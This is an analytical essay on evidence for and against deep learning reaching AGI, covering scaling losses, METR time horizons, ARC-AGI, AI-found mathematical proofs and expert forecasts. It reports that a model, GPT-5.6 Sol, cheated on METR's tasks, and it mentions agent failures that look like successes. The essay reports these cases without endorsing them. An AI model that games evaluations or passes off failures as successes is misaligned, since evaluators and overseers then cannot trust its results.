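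In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the losses of several of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He measured them on OpenAI's own code, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's. GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT, had a loss of about 0.99, and GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki stresses that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but does not know what they will be.

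His expectation is reasonable, since large falls in loss have repeatedly come with new abilities. But AGI requires particular abilities, and no known value of the loss guarantees them all. The loss could fall just as smoothly toward its floor even if the model still couldn't learn from experience after release.

Replacing loss with a capability score doesn't solve the problem. Lewis (2026) points out in *General capability* that nobody has a capability scale on which each unit means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius means the same amount of warming. A straight line or sudden bend in a plot of capability may therefore come from the choice of scale.

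### METR's time horizons

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to interpret: how long a task takes a person. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained, and a program can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. The curve has the form

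P(success) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

Here *t* is the time a person needs to complete the task, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the value of *t* at which P is one half. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

The latest model on METR's page is an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives its 50% horizon as about 17.4 hours and its 80% horizon as about 3.1 hours, which imply a β of about 0.8. On that curve, the model would succeed on 36% of 35-hour tasks and would reach 99% success only on tasks of about three and a half minutes. METR does not publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more short tasks. The 99% figure here is therefore only a rough guide, but it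 shows that a system that succeeds half the time is far from one that people can leave unsupervised.

The growth rate depends on which models and tasks METR includes. METR (2026) reported a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. If growth continued from Mythos Preview at these rates, the horizon would reach a month of work (167 hours) after about 21 months, 14 months and nine or ten months respectively. When METR enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January 2026, its horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4. METR had human timings for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest.

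By 2026 the best models were nearly too capable for the test to measure. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and the 95% confidence interval for Mythos Preview runs from 8.5 to 55 hours. Cheating made the next result even harder to interpret. According to Metavert, METR's June 2026 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a horizon of 11 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if METR leaves out those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. METR considered none of these figures robust.

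Some critics object to the tasks themselves. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that real work often involves other people, shifting goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good. METR accepts much of this. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and it compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire could do in two hours, not someone who knows the project. It has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. For these reasons, Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* rejected the popular view that METR's first study proved AGI would arrive within five years.

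Forecasts from the trend have also been too cautious. In early 2026 a METR researcher noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of the year. Mythos Preview was already close to that in April. The studies are strong evidence that models are rapidly taking on longer technical tasks with clear goals, but much weaker evidence about when a model will be able to do the rest of human work.

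### Three sources of progress

Whether these trends continue depends on what drives them, and the easiest driver to measure is growth in compute. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the start of 2022, or roughly fivefold a year. That growth has slowed. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

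Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 38 benchmarks to give 179 models a single capability score, *C*. They then assumed that

C = k ln F + b

where *F* is the number of training operations, *k* is how much capability extra compute buys, and *b* is the quality of the training recipe. To estimate *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation shared one recipe. The average was 0.168. Among leading models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six.

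This estimate is very uncertain because *k* depends on only 12 models. It ranges from no gain to a 50-fold gain each year. Leading models improved by 0.55 units a year in total, so better recipes account for slightly more than half of the progress under the central estimate. Across the range, their share could be anywhere from under a fifth to about nine tenths.

The method also counts any gain that compute does not explain as "algorithmic", including gains from better training data. Dwarkesh Patel argues in *The sample efficiency black hole* that data explain most of the gains and that models have perhaps not become much better at learning from each example. Compute and algorithms are also hard to separate. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a made-up example of a design that saves 10% of the compute in a small training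 run but makes a large one four times as efficient, so a developer without enough compute for the large run would benefit little from the design.

Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, has seen figures that outsiders lack, and in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) he states that algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ training operations, less than 170 times Chinchilla's 2022 budget. Kaplan adds that outsiders have usually overestimated this compute. If they did so mainly for recent models, Ho and colleagues' method would underestimate algorithmic progress, because it would attribute gains from the recipe to compute. Kaplan still considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to find and test better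 algorithms.

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are the third source. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train models to write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. This training hardly changes how well the underlying model predicts text, so its effect appears as a difference in ability between models with the same loss. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI"AI 限速"倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index based on Ho and colleagues' method.

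| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 (reasons at length) | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 (reasons at length) | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text best but scores below both reasoning models. Forbidding written reasoning is another way to isolate its effect. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* did this on 43 benchmarks and found that GPT-5.5 had a 50% time horizon of only about three minutes. The horizon without written reasoning has doubled about once a year since 2019, much more slowly than METR's. The two horizons are not directly comparable because the tasks differ, but the contrast suggests that written reasoning matters a great deal.

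These gains may not continue at the same rate. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the pace of progress nearly doubled in April 2024, around when developers turned to reasoning models. A second acceleration followed at Anthropic in late 2025. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's investigators concluded that AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of it. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* offers the simpler explanation that each company sped up once, when it scaled up reinforcement learning, and that Anthropic did so later than OpenAI. The public data are not yet enough to show which explanation is right. If it is nostalgebraist's, the recent pace includes a gain that each company can make only once, whereas METR's would mean that better models will help produce still better ones.

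### Limits on data, power and money

If compute grows 2.5-fold a year, a hundredfold increase takes five years. At the sixfold rate of 2023, it would take about two and a half. If algorithmic gains continue at sixfold a year, combining them with 2.5-fold compute growth gives a 15-fold gain each year, and developers would get the equivalent of a hundredfold increase in compute in about 20 months. Across Ho and colleagues' full range for algorithmic progress, the wait could be from about one year to five. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore affects this estimate more than any plausible error in counting chips.

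Data may run short first if developers keep scaling models by training them to predict more text. At Chinchilla's ratio, a hundredfold increase in compute needs ten times as much text. Patel puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens, while a person hears and reads about 200 million by adulthood. The next hundredfold increase in compute would therefore need perhaps a quadrillion tokens. Reinforcement learning gets around part of this shortage, because a model can generate many attempts at a problem and train on those that an automatic checker accepts. But the model must already succeed occasionally, and many kinds of work have no such checker. Developers therefore pay experts to write examples and scoring rules, and Patel reports that the industry supplying this material already earns billions of dollars a year.

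Power also limits scaling. Colossus 2 is the largest AI data centre in operation, with about 946 megawatts for its computers, according to Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking. If its chips perform 5 × 10¹¹ useful operations per joule, which is plausible for recent hardware, the largest training run in the scaling-law table would occupy the whole site for almost five months. A run 100 times larger would need about 95 gigawatts for the same period, roughly a fifth of average US electricity use. More efficient chips would reduce that, and developers can spread a run over several sites or a longer time, but they can't repeat hundredfold increases for long.

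Second Thoughts estimates that a leading model costs several billion dollars to develop and that only five companies have been able to spend that much. Part of the early growth also came from a one-time advantage, since the world was already making nearly 100 million graphics chips a year before ChatGPT and manufacturers could turn that capacity to AI. These limits make it unlikely that compute can keep growing as fast as it did in 2022 and 2023, though they don't show that progress will stop before AGI. Forecasts that extend the trends of those years therefore depend on better algorithms to make up the difference.

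### Consequences for the narrow form

The measurements support the narrow form less than the smooth scaling law suggests. Around 2020, the recipe was to train a larger network to predict more text. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's losses barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, apart from GPT-4.5, and that almost all of the company's progress over nearly three years therefore came from later stages of training and from reasoning. Someone who predicted in 2020 that the recipe would be enough would have missed the main change.

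Text prediction has become important again since then. OpenAI's prediction losses fell steeply in 2026, which Pachocki attributes mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and only partly to automation. Supporters of the narrow form can also reply that today's recipe includes reinforcement learning and long reasoning, and that developers need only scale those up. That definition is fair for a prediction made now. But if supporters add each successful new method to the recipe, no progress could count against their claim, and the narrow form would gradually become the broad one.

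More efficient designs, better data and reinforcement learning change how developers train a network, but the method is still deep learning. Rapid algorithmic progress therefore does not count against the broad form of the claim, and it could bring AGI sooner than the growth in compute alone would suggest. Interpretability researchers may then have to understand models trained with methods that did not exist when they developed their tools.

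## What AI systems can and cannot yet do

No known value of the loss guarantees a particular ability, so the most direct evidence for the deep learning premise is what finished systems can do. Tests are especially useful when sceptics committed to them before anyone knew the result. In January 2022, LeCun told the podcaster Lex Fridman that a text-trained model, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. A year later, GPT-4 could answer this correctly. But the example was circulating online by then, and one correct answer is weak evidence about world models in general. Other sceptics have designed tests that are harder to pass by luck or memory.

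### Apple's puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, Apple, 2025) tests whether models trained to reason at length can follow long chains of logic. Models may have seen the answers to standard mathematics questions in training, so the researchers used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise one step at a time, and checked every move with a simulator. In one of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *N* disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

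Ordinary language models did as well as reasoning models on the easiest puzzles. The reasoning models did better on harder ones, but both kinds failed every time once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had not reached their output limit. Giving them the solution procedure hardly helped. Marcus titled his commentary "A knockout blow for LLMs?"

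In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) found two faults in the design of the Apple researchers' tests. One puzzle involves pairs of people crossing a river in a small boat, under rules about who may stay with whom. With six or more pairs and a boat for three, no solution exists, yet the researchers counted the models' answers as failures. In the Tower of Hanoi, the models had to list every move within a limit of 64,000 tokens, and some wrote that they were stopping because the list was too long. When Lawsen instead asked for a short program to print the moves for 15 disks, the models produced one.

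The output limit explains only part of the collapse. If each move takes about ten tokens, 12 disks need about 41,000 tokens and 13 need about 82,000, so the limit rules out success only from 13 disks up, but the models were already failing at about ten. The short program is not strong evidence of reasoning either, because many textbooks print it. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2025) repeated both puzzles in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*. When they used only solvable river crossings, models solved puzzles with more than 100 pairs. But the models still had trouble at around eight disks, even when they could give their answer a few moves at a time.

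In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, published in November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues reported a perfect solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked a language model for one move at a time, sampled several answers, and accepted an answer once it led by enough votes. LeCun's formula for compounding errors implies that long tasks need a low error rate per step, and voting lowers that rate. However, people had divided up the task and supplied the procedure. The Apple study correctly found that the models of early 2025 could not carry out a long procedure accurately in one pass, but developers could still use such models to build systems that could complete one.

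### ARC-AGI

Chollet's ARC-AGI series has run for longer. In the first two versions, each task shows a few small coloured grids before and after a change, such as objects falling as if under gravity. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Every task has a different rule, so memorised answers should be little help.

In the 2025 ARC Prize competition, the best entry solved 24.03% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. The organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), concluded that the reasoning of leading models was still limited by how well their training covered the relevant knowledge. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, said on its website that new ideas were "still needed." A year later, Yi-Chia Chen's winning system solved 91.25%, according to Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The system used open-source AI and ran without internet access, according to the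 team's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

ARC-AGI-3 replaced the grids with short games in March 2026. The player gets no instructions and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. Chollet (2026) found that people could solve every game, while the best AI systems scored below 1%. ARC Prize (2026) described this as the gap between following instructions and learning in unfamiliar situations. The scoring made the gap look wider because ARC Prize squares an agent's efficiency relative to people, as The Decoder explains. An agent that finishes a level in twice as many actions as the human standard gets 25%, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%.

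| Test | Earlier AI score | Best score by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | at least 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | 24.03% (2025 competition winner) | 91.25% (2026 competition winner) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | 0.26% (March 2026) | 81.2% with standard software, 100% with the developer's own |

Most of the gain on ARC-AGI-3 came in the second half of 2026. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Its score depended heavily on its harness, the software that passes information between the model and the game. It scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its reasoning between moves.

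Developers may also have trained for this kind of test. In July, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 made the first big improvement on ARC-AGI-3, raising the record from 7.8% to 30.2%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that it improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games. In a game with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before its first move. In one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Training on similar games would explain this pattern, but nobody outside Anthropic knows what data the company used.

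A model can score well on the older ARC puzzles without being general. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters, trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone. Training it and generating its answers took just over four hours on one graphics chip. It solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks but only about 17% of those in ARC-AGI-2.

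The series leaves little support for the view that deep networks can only repeat what their training covered. It is weaker evidence that a model could learn an unfamiliar job as efficiently as an unfamiliar game. AGI would require this under the foundation's own definition, which is the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can.

### Mathematics in 2026

Open research problems are a better guard against memorisation because there is no answer to memorise. OpenAI began training a new internal model on August 28, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, by September 21 the model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and more than 100 other open problems.

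On October 6, OpenAI published 722 of the model's manuscripts, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation with about 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt, whereas the Navier–Stokes work had used a large team of agents and reportedly millions of dollars of computing.

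IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists among the results a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how well computers can approximate the answers to hard problems, and a solution to the free group factor problem, open since the 1940s. About 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after the release because of a sign error.

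Another manuscript proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. The function's zeros describe how prime numbers are spread along the number line. The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is the much stronger claim that every non-trivial zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. It was about 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each logical step.

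The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day, based on four checks. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Lean's standard mathematics library. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) also found that the proof used only Lean's three standard axioms. Anthropic later used Claude to shorten the proof to 76,000 lines, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI #196*.

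Alpöge and Claude worked on the proof together for months. IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that one idea, the length of a chain of constructions in the argument, came from Claude, and that Alpöge had limited mastery of some of the mathematics involved. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) quotes him as writing that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is better evidence of how hard a problem AI can help solve than OpenAI's single-prompt results, which better show what a model can do without a mathematician guiding it.

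### How much of the credit belongs to deep learning

Besides a trained network, these systems run code, search through candidate answers, use proof checkers and sometimes work together. Marcus argued in 2025 that models that rely on code interpreters vindicate neurosymbolic AI, the combination of neural networks with explicit rules and symbols that he has long recommended. On this reading, the recent gains came from adding the symbolic components he had said were missing.

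*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) offers some evidence for the symbolic side. Its program uses no neural network and searches for the simplest set of rules that fits a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural system that had won in 2025, it scored 31.53% on the competition's leaderboard. This suggests that explicit search can add something that a network lacks, although the combined system still scored far below the 91.25% that Chen's system reached in the same year's competition.

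The reply to Marcus is that the trained network chooses and directs the tools. A code interpreter runs whatever program it receives but doesn't decide which program to write. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra turned unfamiliar games into logical rules and invented its own shorthand for planning moves. This was symbolic reasoning, as Marcus would expect, but the network had learned to make the symbols for those games without an engineer supplying them.

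Tools that people design for a particular task also do badly in the comparison. The Decoder reports that a hand-built harness raised a model's score to 97.1% on a game the harness's designers knew but left it at 0% on an unfamiliar one. According to ARC Prize, a programmer added software to one prize-winning ARC-AGI-3 entry to generate several moves and choose between them, but the entry's best run had all of that software switched off.

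The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% when the software discarded its reasoning after each action and 38.3% when the software kept it and summarised older material. Chollet accepts such general-purpose memory settings if they are available to all customers and were not developed for the test. The system is no less a product of deep learning with these settings, since they preserve what the network itself produced, but its score measures the whole system, including the memory software.

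Proof checkers mostly certify results that something else has found. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* gives the example of an OpenAI model that solved a geometry problem posed by Paul Erdős. Its proof was 18 pages of ordinary mathematical prose, which others later turned into 1.2 million lines of Lean. A checker can contribute more when developers use it to supply the reward during training, but the network still has to learn how to find proofs. A team of agents is also mainly a product of deep learning if each agent is a trained network.

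The evidence therefore favours the broad form of the premise. Today's strongest systems combine a trained network with other software, but most of their ability to handle new problems seems to come from the network. Whether the narrow form holds depends on whether "today's recipe" includes that software and, as discussed earlier, reinforcement learning.

### What a checker can certify

Mathematics suits AI unusually well because a computer can tell a valid proof from an invalid one. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt. With a perfect checker, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is

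P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt has a 10% chance of success, 50 attempts with a checker give a 99.5% chance of a verified solution. Without a checker, the user has 50 answers, about five of them right, and no way to know which. OpenAI could also discard failures, on a larger scale. It could pose about 4,000 problems and publish 372 families of results, and the failures used only computing time. But an agent that manages a company's accounts cannot make 50 attempts and discard 49.

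Checking also requires a precise statement of the goal. Lean's library already contained one for the Riemann hypothesis, but nobody can write an equivalent for good medical care or a fair settlement between neighbours. Success in mathematics shows that deep learning can produce long, original and correct chains of reasoning, which many sceptics doubted, but not that a model will notice when someone has set it the wrong goal or judge well when experts disagree about the result.

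People could also trust the Riemann proof without understanding Claude. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts statistical AI models with Lean's checker, a small program that applies fixed logical rules. Where such a checker exists, it removes much of the need for interpretability, at least for judging the output. It can't show what a model would do with access to a bank account, so interpretability is still needed for most of the work AGI would do.

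### Abilities still missing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores models on ten abilities, each worth up to ten points. This is useful here because a model can't make up for a weakness in one ability with a strength in another.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
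| Reasoning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics, which the test sets at the level of a well-educated adult, so proving the Riemann hypothesis would not raise the score. Results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that later models would gain on reasoning and perhaps working memory. But a model with full marks for everything except storing memories would still score only 90.

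Storing memories is close to what Sutton and Hassabis mean by continual learning. A new employee becomes more useful over months because experience changes how they work. A model with fixed weights must rely on notes or on its context, the text it can consult at one time. Hendrycks and colleagues call such substitutes "capability contortions". GPT-6 Astra's results show that these substitutes can be very effective within one game, but a job lasts much longer. The leading ARC entries of 2025 did change the weights, using test-time training, which briefly trains a network on the examples in each puzzle before it answers. This shows that deep networks can learn after their main training, but not that they can accumulate skills for years without losing old ones.

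Whether models can now learn from few examples depends on whether their training text counts as experience. If it does not, ARC-AGI-3 suggests that the best models can learn this way, since they learn a new game in fewer actions than most people. Models still learn slowly during training, which is a handicap in fields where developers have too little data to compensate.

Physical skill is absent from the ten abilities, although Hassabis's definition requires it. There is no supply of training data for robots comparable to the internet's text, so developers have to collect much of it by operating machines. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence reported in *π0.5* that a robot controlled by a deep network could tidy kitchens and bedrooms in homes that were not in its training data, though it sometimes failed. Slow progress in robotics could delay AGI under a definition that includes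 physical work. But it is little evidence that AGI needs a different method, because deep learning has also produced much of the progress in robotics.

AI systems cannot yet work reliably for long periods without supervision, and this is the gap with the clearest recent measurements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that runs finished models. These rates are well below what METR's time horizons might suggest, probably in part because METR's tasks are self-contained, unlike a company's research.

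Success rates are rising quickly, and an agent that fails at half its tasks can still save a researcher time if the failures are easy to see. Failures that look like successes take up much more time, because someone has to check everything. OpenAI found that people were still central to its research. To replace them, an AI would have to finish longer tasks and recognise when it has not finished them.

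## What experts and forecasters expect

People who have to plan for AGI often turn to expert opinion, because test results show only what AI systems can do now. Few surveys cover both when AGI will arrive and which method will produce it.

### Whether current approaches are enough

Critics of the deep learning premise often cite a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) reports that 76% in the AAAI survey thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The survey had 475 respondents. About 67% worked mainly in universities and 19% in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. The 76% is probably a share of fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 55% answered the questions on reasoning,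 for example, and 31% answered those on robots and other embodied AI.

The question tests the narrow form of the premise. Someone who thinks AGI needs a new way of storing memories, and expects a deep network to provide it, would answer "unlikely" and still accept the broad form. Fortune (2025) presented the result as support for LeCun. It supports his doubts about scaling up language models but is not evidence against deep learning in general.

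The answers are also old. AAAI's panel worked on its study from summer 2024 to spring 2025. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, during that period, so respondents may have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included such models. Late in 2024, the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 2%. OpenAI's o3 then raised it to 24%, and by the end of 2025 it was 40.7%, according to Epoch AI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November 2026. The survey is therefore a poor guide to what the same people would answer today, although this progress doesn't show that the 76% were wrong, since much of it came from changes to the methods.

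Another of AAAI's questions is closer to the broad form. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 61.8% thought AI would need at least 50% symbolic techniques to reason at a human level. Scientific American's *Could Symbolic AI Unlock Human-Like Intelligence?* reports that the vast majority of members did not expect neural networks alone to match human intelligence. If half of human-level reasoning has to come from explicit logic, the broad form is doubtful. But it is unclear what "50%" means. When a network finds a proof and a checker verifies it, the system might be half symbolic if we count its components, but almost entirely neural if we consider only which part found the proof.

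### Arrival dates in surveys of researchers

The largest survey of AI timelines is the 2023 round of a series that the research group AI Impacts began in 2016. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading venues. One group estimated when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and another estimated when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply. Both standards are stricter than most definitions of AGI, because they include physical work and require machines to cost less than human workers.

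Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability. The researchers fitted a smooth curve Fᵢ(t) to each person's answers, giving the probability that the milestone arrives by year *t*, and averaged the curves of all *n* respondents:

F(t) = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t))/n

The headline date is the year in which F reaches 50%.

| Survey round | 50% date for all tasks | 50% date for all occupations |
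|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 |

The date for all tasks hardly changed in the first six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate survey conducted in late 2019, also gave 2060. ChatGPT was released between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and the date came forward by 13 years. The figures for the fourth round come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts published that round only in September 2026, so even the newest results in the series predate most of the progress of the past two years.

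The choice of question affects the answers even more than ChatGPT did. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should also be able to do every, or nearly every, occupation. Yet the 2023 round's dates for tasks and occupations are 69 years apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. The occupations group first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon and lorry driver, and only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap.

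The researchers also tested the effect of wording by asking some respondents for the year in which the chance of machines doing all tasks would reach 50%, and others for the chance that this would happen by a given year. The 50% date was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. Quoting 2047 alone therefore leaves out a range of several decades.

### Surveys and forecasting platforms in 2026

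The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events). LEAP defines AGI as outperforming the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the human cost. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the panel's median date for AGI in April and May 2026 was 2050. Lee contrasts this with the investor Nathan Benaich's annual report on AI, which predicted "AGI 2027" in October 2026. Benaich gave no definition, so it will be hard to tell whether the prediction has come true.

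Grace and colleagues note that the median date for AGI on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* puts it at 2033 in early 2026, with a 25% chance by 2029. TechBullion misreports the date from the 2023 survey as 2040 instead of 2047, so its figures need some caution. If they are right and refer to the same question, the median moved from 2031 to 2033 during a year of rapid progress.

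The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about both date and method in October 2026. It defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results:

| When will AGI arrive? | Share | What does it need? | Share |
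|---|---|---|---|
| It already exists | 22.3% | A fundamental breakthrough | 52.4% |
| Within two years | 24.3% | Current methods might be enough | 26.2% |
| In three to five years | 19.4% | Current methods are enough | 19.4% |

About 66% thought that AGI was here or would arrive within five years, and 52.4% thought that it needed a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to 118.4%, so at least 18% of respondents held both views. The sample is small, and even a random one of this size would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. Still, it shows that people who doubt current methods often give short forecasts, so we can't conclude from AAAI's 76% that AGI is far away. A "fundamental breakthrough" could also be a new kind of deep network, so these answers provide little evidence about the broad form.

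### Forecasts by named people

Individual forecasters give reasons for their forecasts, and some define their terms. Legg's latest forecast comes from a November 2026 report by Digg, and Amodei's comes from his 2025 essay on interpretability. Lee reports the forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*. TechBullion reports the forecast of Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, and Epoch AI describes the view of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize.

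| Forecaster | Forecast | What would arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei (2025) | As soon as 2026 or 2027 | The equivalent of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" |
| Legg (November 2026) | 65% chance before 2028 | Minimal AGI |
| Kokotajlo (April 2026) | 2028 | AI that can replace the programmers at an AI company |
| Hassabis (October 2026) | Within two to three years | A system with every human cognitive ability |
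| Karpathy (by early 2026) | About a decade away | AGI |
| Erdil | Several decades away | AGI |

Which forecast is more optimistic can depend on the definition of AGI. If minimal AGI arrives at the end of 2027, Legg's gap of three to six years would put full AGI between the end of 2030 and the end of 2033. Hassabis expects something close to full AGI by late 2029, which is later than Legg's date for minimal AGI but earlier than that range for full AGI. Hassabis's forecast has also changed. Earlier in the year, TechBullion reported that he saw roughly a 50% chance by 2030.

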